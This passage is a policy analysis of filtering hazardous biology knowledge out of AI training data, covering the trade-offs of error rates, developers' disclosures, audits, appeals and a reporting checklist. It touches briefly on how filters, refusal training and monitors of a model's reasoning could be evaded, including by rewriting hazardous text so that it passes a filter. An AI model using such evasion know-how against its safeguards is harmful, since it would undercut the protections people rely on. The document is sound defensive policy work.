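
When removed knowledge is easy to restore, a filter's mistakes do less harm, but its correct removals also provide less protection. A legitimate user loses at most the effort of restoring what was wrongly removed. An attacker who thinks the knowledge is worth more than that effort can restore it too. Anyone who defends a broad filter on the grounds that users can easily recover what they lost is therefore also conceding that the filter protects against very little.

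The amounts may be small. Maiwald and colleagues put c at about $80 for their largest protein model. They estimate that it would be less than $100 for O'Brien and colleagues' language model, assuming that suitable data is available.

In the rule for setting a threshold, a lower c reduces the harm from both a missed document and a wrongful removal. If both harms fall in proportion, their ratio R and the best threshold stay the same, but the value of having the filter changes.

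The symmetry holds best for published weights, where everyone faces roughly the same c. A company that hosts its model can make restoration very easy for an approved laboratory and very hard for anyone else, which is the main attraction of vetting. But the symmetry returns with some further safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject. It stopped filtered models from answering biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt. This closes a gap in the filter, but it also stops a vaccine researcher from getting answers by supplying the abstract.

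Legitimate users are also less likely than attackers to notice what a filter has removed. An attacker looking for a particular dangerous method will notice that the model doesn't have it, but someone who reads a fluent, wrong answer about botulism may not realize that anything is missing, and so won't try to restore it. For that person, a false positive does its full damage, however low c is.

### Models that can search

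Sceptics of hazard filters argue that search tools have made the filters much less useful, because a model with search can look up public knowledge that even a perfect filter kept out of its training data. Stopping the model from using what it finds takes refusal training or monitoring, and if those work well, the filter seems redundant. Sceptics also doubt that a filter can be both narrow and effective. A capable model might work out the missing facts from the science that remains, and a filter broad enough to prevent this could remove much useful biology and chemistry.

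Researchers don't yet know how far models can fill such gaps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter, and whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. But they say the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages a filter missed or from a handful of search results.

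O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for facts that anyone can read off a page, but weaker when the hard part is understanding and combining many technical papers, because a strong model could help with that even if it hadn't been trained on any of them.

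Rathi and Radford offer a different reply, that filters and monitors strengthen each other. They argue that a model without the background has to reason at length about the subject before it can help, which gives a monitor much more to read. This works only if models keep reasoning in text that a monitor can follow. It also applies only to hosted models, since a developer who publishes weights cannot monitor what people do with them. Search may weaken a filter on published weights too, but the developer has fewer other safeguards.

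If the sceptics are right about search, false positives also matter less. A model that can look up the hepatitis study its filter removed has lost only some convenience and perhaps some fluency in the subject. The loss is larger where search isn't available, such as on a hospital computer with no internet connection, or where the model answers from memory when it should have searched.

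## Reporting what was removed and letting others check it

After a developer has read what its filter removed and tested its model, it still has to decide how much to publish. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they judged success. The developers' own documents, including those from 2026, mostly support this finding.

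### What developers disclose

Among the large companies, OpenAI seems to have disclosed the most about a hazard filter used for a released model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the filter in one sentence. In OpenAI's safety paper on the same models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add that the company also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, but they don't name the datasets.

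Wallace and colleagues tried to measure what the halving achieved by comparing gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, after training both to stop refusing. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, because it matches gpt-oss on general tests and its training data had no such cut. But the biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

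The paper's comparison tests the halving better than it tests the filter, because the paper doesn't report whether o4-mini's data went through the same filter. The two models may also differ in other ways. A small effect from halving is unsurprising, because most facts appear in more than one document.

Google's descriptions of its filtering have become less specific. *Gemma* (2024) lists heuristics and model-based classifiers for harmful or low-quality content. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, in a passage on policies against content such as hate speech, sexual material and instructions for harmful activities. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the aim as reducing "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and names no tool. The wording of all three fits a toxicity filter better than a hazard filter,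 since it concerns a model's output more than its knowledge.

Anthropic is no more specific in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods but doesn't say what the classifiers looked for. It also describes its protections against the model helping with chemical and biological weapons, including access controls, a bug bounty and classifiers that check conversations, but doesn't list training-data filtering among them. Anthropic may not have used a hazard filter for this model, or may have used one and left it out.

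Meta's disclosure for Llama 4 illustrates a different gap, between reporting where training data came from and reporting what filters removed. Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page reproduces Meta's figures of 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The text came from public sources, licensed sources and Meta's own products. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers' openness, gave Meta a 1 for naming how it acquires data. A developer can earn that score without revealing anything about what its filters removed.

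The table compares how each team or company describes its filtering of pretraining data.

| Source | Filter mentioned | Target named | Share removed | Error rate | Tests of adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Blocklist and classifier | Proxy knowledge in biology | Yes, for each stage of training | On test documents only | School and college biology, as a chart |
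| Chen and colleagues | Classifier | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | On synthetic documents only | Chemistry and biology questions |
| Wallace and colleagues (gpt-oss) | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Same four kinds of hazard, especially biosecurity | No, but several biology datasets roughly halved | No | None that isolates the filter |
| Google (Gemma 3) | Safety filtering | Harmful content in general | No | No | No |
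| Google DeepMind (Gemma 4) | Filtering, tool unnamed | Unwanted or unsafe utterances | No | No | No |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5 and Fable 5) | Classification | No | No | No | None tied to a filter |

The first two rows describe research experiments, and the rest describe released products.

### Why outsiders could audit C4

Everything an auditor of C4 needed was public. The source was the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and the blocklist was in an open code repository. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus once and hosted the result, so nobody else had to pay to rebuild it. The compressed files take up 305 gigabytes with the blocklist applied and 380 without it, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive. They also set up a searchable index and a public page where others could discuss what they found.

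An outsider can't do the same for most hazard filters. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not its corpus or filter. Anyone can test what gpt-oss knows, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, the larger gpt-oss model nearly matches OpenAI's o3. That is encouraging for people who use it for health advice, but it doesn't show that the filter did no harm, because an unfiltered gpt-oss might have scored higher.

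The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues is an exception, since they had no product to protect and published their unfiltered corpora.

### The case for an audit

People have no way of finding out that a filter has discarded their text. Anthropic says website owners can easily tell when its crawler has visited their pages, but a visit doesn't show whether a classifier later removed those pages. An HIV charity might leave its site open to crawlers so that chatbots give better advice, and never learn that its pages were left out of the training data.

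An undetected error in a filter does more harm when developers reuse the filter. OpenAI applied filters from GPT-4o to gpt-oss, so any mistake in them probably affected both models. Reuse also makes an audit more useful, because one careful study of a filter would inform readers about every model that depends on it.

Errors are also much cheaper to fix before training. Dodge and colleagues recall that GPT-3's developers discovered only after training that a bug in their filtering had let some test questions into the corpus. Retraining would have cost too much, so they kept the model and analysed the bug's effects. A developer who discovers after training that a filter removed most papers on antibiotic resistance will probably make the same choice.

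Some developers may also want to cite a filter as evidence of safety. O'Brien and colleagues discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. In one kind, the developer argues that a model lacks the ability to do something dangerous. A filter could support that argument, but only if a reviewer knows how much hazardous text the filter missed. Regulators therefore have a reason to want an audit even if they care little about false positives.

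Whether audits should be mandatory remains an open question. Requiring them only of developers who filter would discourage filtering, since a company could avoid the audit by not filtering. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring every large developer to state whether it used a hazard filter, and requiring error rates only from those that cite the filter as a safeguard. Small research groups could then experiment without hiring auditors. Voluntary disclosure has had some time to work, and Google's reports on Gemma give little reason to expect it to improve on its own.

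### The discard as an index of hazardous text

The most serious objection to publishing what a filter removed is that it would help people find dangerous documents. O'Brien and colleagues withheld what their filter removed for this reason.

How much a published list would help depends on the filter. Write r for recall, p for the share of hazardous documents in the corpus and s for the share of the corpus that the filter removed. The discard's precision is r × p / s. Dividing that by p shows how much more common hazardous documents are in the discard than in the corpus:

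enrichment = r / s

The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of web documents. If its recall on the web was 98%, as on the test set, hazardous documents are about 12 times as common among the removed documents as in the whole corpus, but an attacker would still have 34.5 million documents to search. If a filter had 90% recall and removed only 0.1% of the corpus, hazardous documents would be 900 times as common among those it removed. The objection to publishing the list of removed documents therefore gets stronger as filters improve, and a developer with a very precise filter should never publish it.

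A developer can publish removal rates without identifying the removed pages. For example, it could report that its filter removed 12% of documents on HIV care and 22% of those on antibiotic resistance, which would give clinicians the information they need. Rates by source need more caution, because reporting that the filter removed 95% of one small archive would show readers where to look for hazardous material. Combining small sources into broad groups, such as "medical journals" or "programming forums", avoids this.

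Precision is just as safe to publish, along with its confidence interval and the labellers' definition of a target. Readers should also see some of the mistakes. The developer could draw 200 of the discarded documents at random, have experts label them, and publish only the ones the experts agreed were harmless. It would also report how many it held back, because readers couldn't otherwise tell how common false positives are. If it held back 30 as hazardous and 10 as disputed, readers could work out that precision was between 15% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error. They could also read the other 160 documents and judge for themselves whether they were harmless.

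### Evasion, cost and trade secrets

Developers might also worry that publishing a filter's rules would help people evade it. That is a strong reason to keep a chatbot's safeguards secret, since someone who gets past them receives a dangerous answer immediately. Evading a training-data filter is slower and less rewarding. Someone would have to already know the hazardous material, write it up in a form that passes the filter, put it online, and wait for a crawler to collect it and a developer to train on it. A group that wanted to spread dangerous knowledge might still try, so developers have some reason to keep exact thresholds and full word lists private.

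Even a partial disclosure can be informative. O'Brien and colleagues printed 100 randomly chosen blocklist terms, which is enough to estimate what share of the list is ordinary laboratory vocabulary to within about ten percentage points. If the filter is a classifier, the developer can describe the training labels and the instructions it gave the labellers.

An audit needs far fewer expert-labelled examples than training a classifier, which makes labelling expensive. If two experts each spent five minutes on 400 documents, they would take about 67 hours and cost $10,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 time to train the larger gpt-oss model, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The labelling would add about a quarter of one percent to that. Searching for misses would cost more, and training an unfiltered version at full size would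 double the training cost. A reasonable rule could require the cheap measurements from every large developer and accept smaller paired models for the rest.

The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. Stella Biderman, who worked on the filtering study with O'Brien, told Fortune that companies keep pretraining details private because of competition and copyright risks (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). A table of removal rates by source could reveal which sources a company uses and roughly how much it takes from each, so companies facing copyright lawsuits would have good reason not to publish one.

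A developer could run its filter on a public corpus and publish the removal rates without disclosing anything about its own sources. This would also make different companies' filters comparable for the first time. The corpus has to be recent. C4 would be a poor choice because its pages date from April 2019 or earlier, so it lacks pages about COVID-19, which were a common false positive for the biology filter. The developer would still need to measure precision on its own corpus, because the mix of documents may be different.

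### Vetted auditors

An outside auditor should check the numbers that the developer can't fully explain in public. WMDP already restricts its biology papers on hazardous topics to people who register. Registration is enough for proxy knowledge, but for truly dangerous text the auditor could work on the developer's computers, read a random sample and leave with only the counts.

Companies already give outsiders comparable access to models. Anthropic lets external evaluators test versions of its models that haven't been trained to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to test it. Letting outsiders examine the data a filter removed seems a modest further step, although some companies may consider their data more sensitive than their models.

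The audit team should include people who use material related to the hazardous topics, such as an infectious-disease doctor, a vaccine researcher and, for a cyber filter, someone who defends networks. A biosecurity specialist can judge well whether the filter missed something, but is less likely to notice if it also removed most of the guidance on HIV treatment.

A developer that selects and pays its own auditors can also ignore them. That would be harder if the developer published the auditors' recommendations and its reasons for rejecting any. OpenAI did something similar in an appendix to the gpt-oss model card, which lists outside experts' recommendations on its safety testing, including some the company did not adopt.

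### Letting people appeal

Dodge and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a corpus give others a place to report problems. A hazard filter needs a more careful version of this, because if anyone could submit a page and learn whether the filter had removed it, an attacker could use the service to find hazardous documents or to revise a page until it passed.

The developer could limit appeals to people who can prove that they run the site, and cap the number of pages they may ask about. It could also report results for a whole site instead of page by page. A medical journal, for example, might learn that the filter had removed about a third of its articles, which would be enough for it to ask why. Patient forums and small clinics are less likely to know that they can appeal, so the developer should also accept complaints made on their behalf by professional bodies and patient groups.

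A successful appeal can't change a model that has already finished training, but it can correct the filter before the next model is trained. The developer should therefore publish the date by which it will review complaints, and say whether it retested the filter afterwards. Adding a wrongly removed site to a list of exceptions would restore that site, but the filter would still remove pages from similar ones.

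### What current rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they obtained, selected and curated their training data, including any filtering. Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities if asked, but they don't have to publish it. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk.

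The Act also requires a public summary of the training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, developers give a general description of their measures to avoid or remove illegal content. Those measures include some toxicity filtering. But most virology papers and vulnerability reports are legal, so a developer could fill in that part of the template without mentioning a hazard filter.

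The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code describe their safety measures in a report to the AI Office.

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data and why. A sentence like the one in OpenAI's model card might be enough to meet this requirement.

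These provisions require developers to describe their filtering in general terms, but not to report a filter's precision, its removal rates by topic or examples of its mistakes.

### A reporting checklist

A reviewer can mark each item below as published, shown only to a vetted auditor, or missing. The items on errors require the developer to have sampled the removed data and tested the model for adjacent knowledge.

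| Item | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Use of a filter | Whether it used a hazard filter at all, and which other models share it |
| Target | A written definition, with examples of borderline text and how the filter should treat it |
| Method | Blocklist, classifier or both; where the labels came from; whether the filter removes passages or whole documents |
| Threshold | How the developer chose it, and how many false removals it considers as bad as one miss |
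| Amount removed | Share of documents and share of tokens, for each stage of training |
| Replacement | What text, if any, took the place of the removed documents |
| Precision | An estimate from a random sample of the real discard, with a 95% interval and the experts' rate of disagreement |
| Misses | Estimated recall on the real corpus, how reviewers looked for misses, and how many could remain undetected |
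| Adjacent topics | Removal rates for topics chosen in advance, broken down by broad type of source and by language |
| Examples | Randomly drawn false positives, with the number of documents held back as hazardous or disputed |
| Effect on the model | Scores on each adjacent subject with and without the filter, and the smallest loss the test could have detected |
| Outside review | Who checked the figures, what they could see, who paid them, and which recommendations the developer rejected |
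| Appeals | Who can complain, when the developer will respond, and what it changed after earlier complaints |
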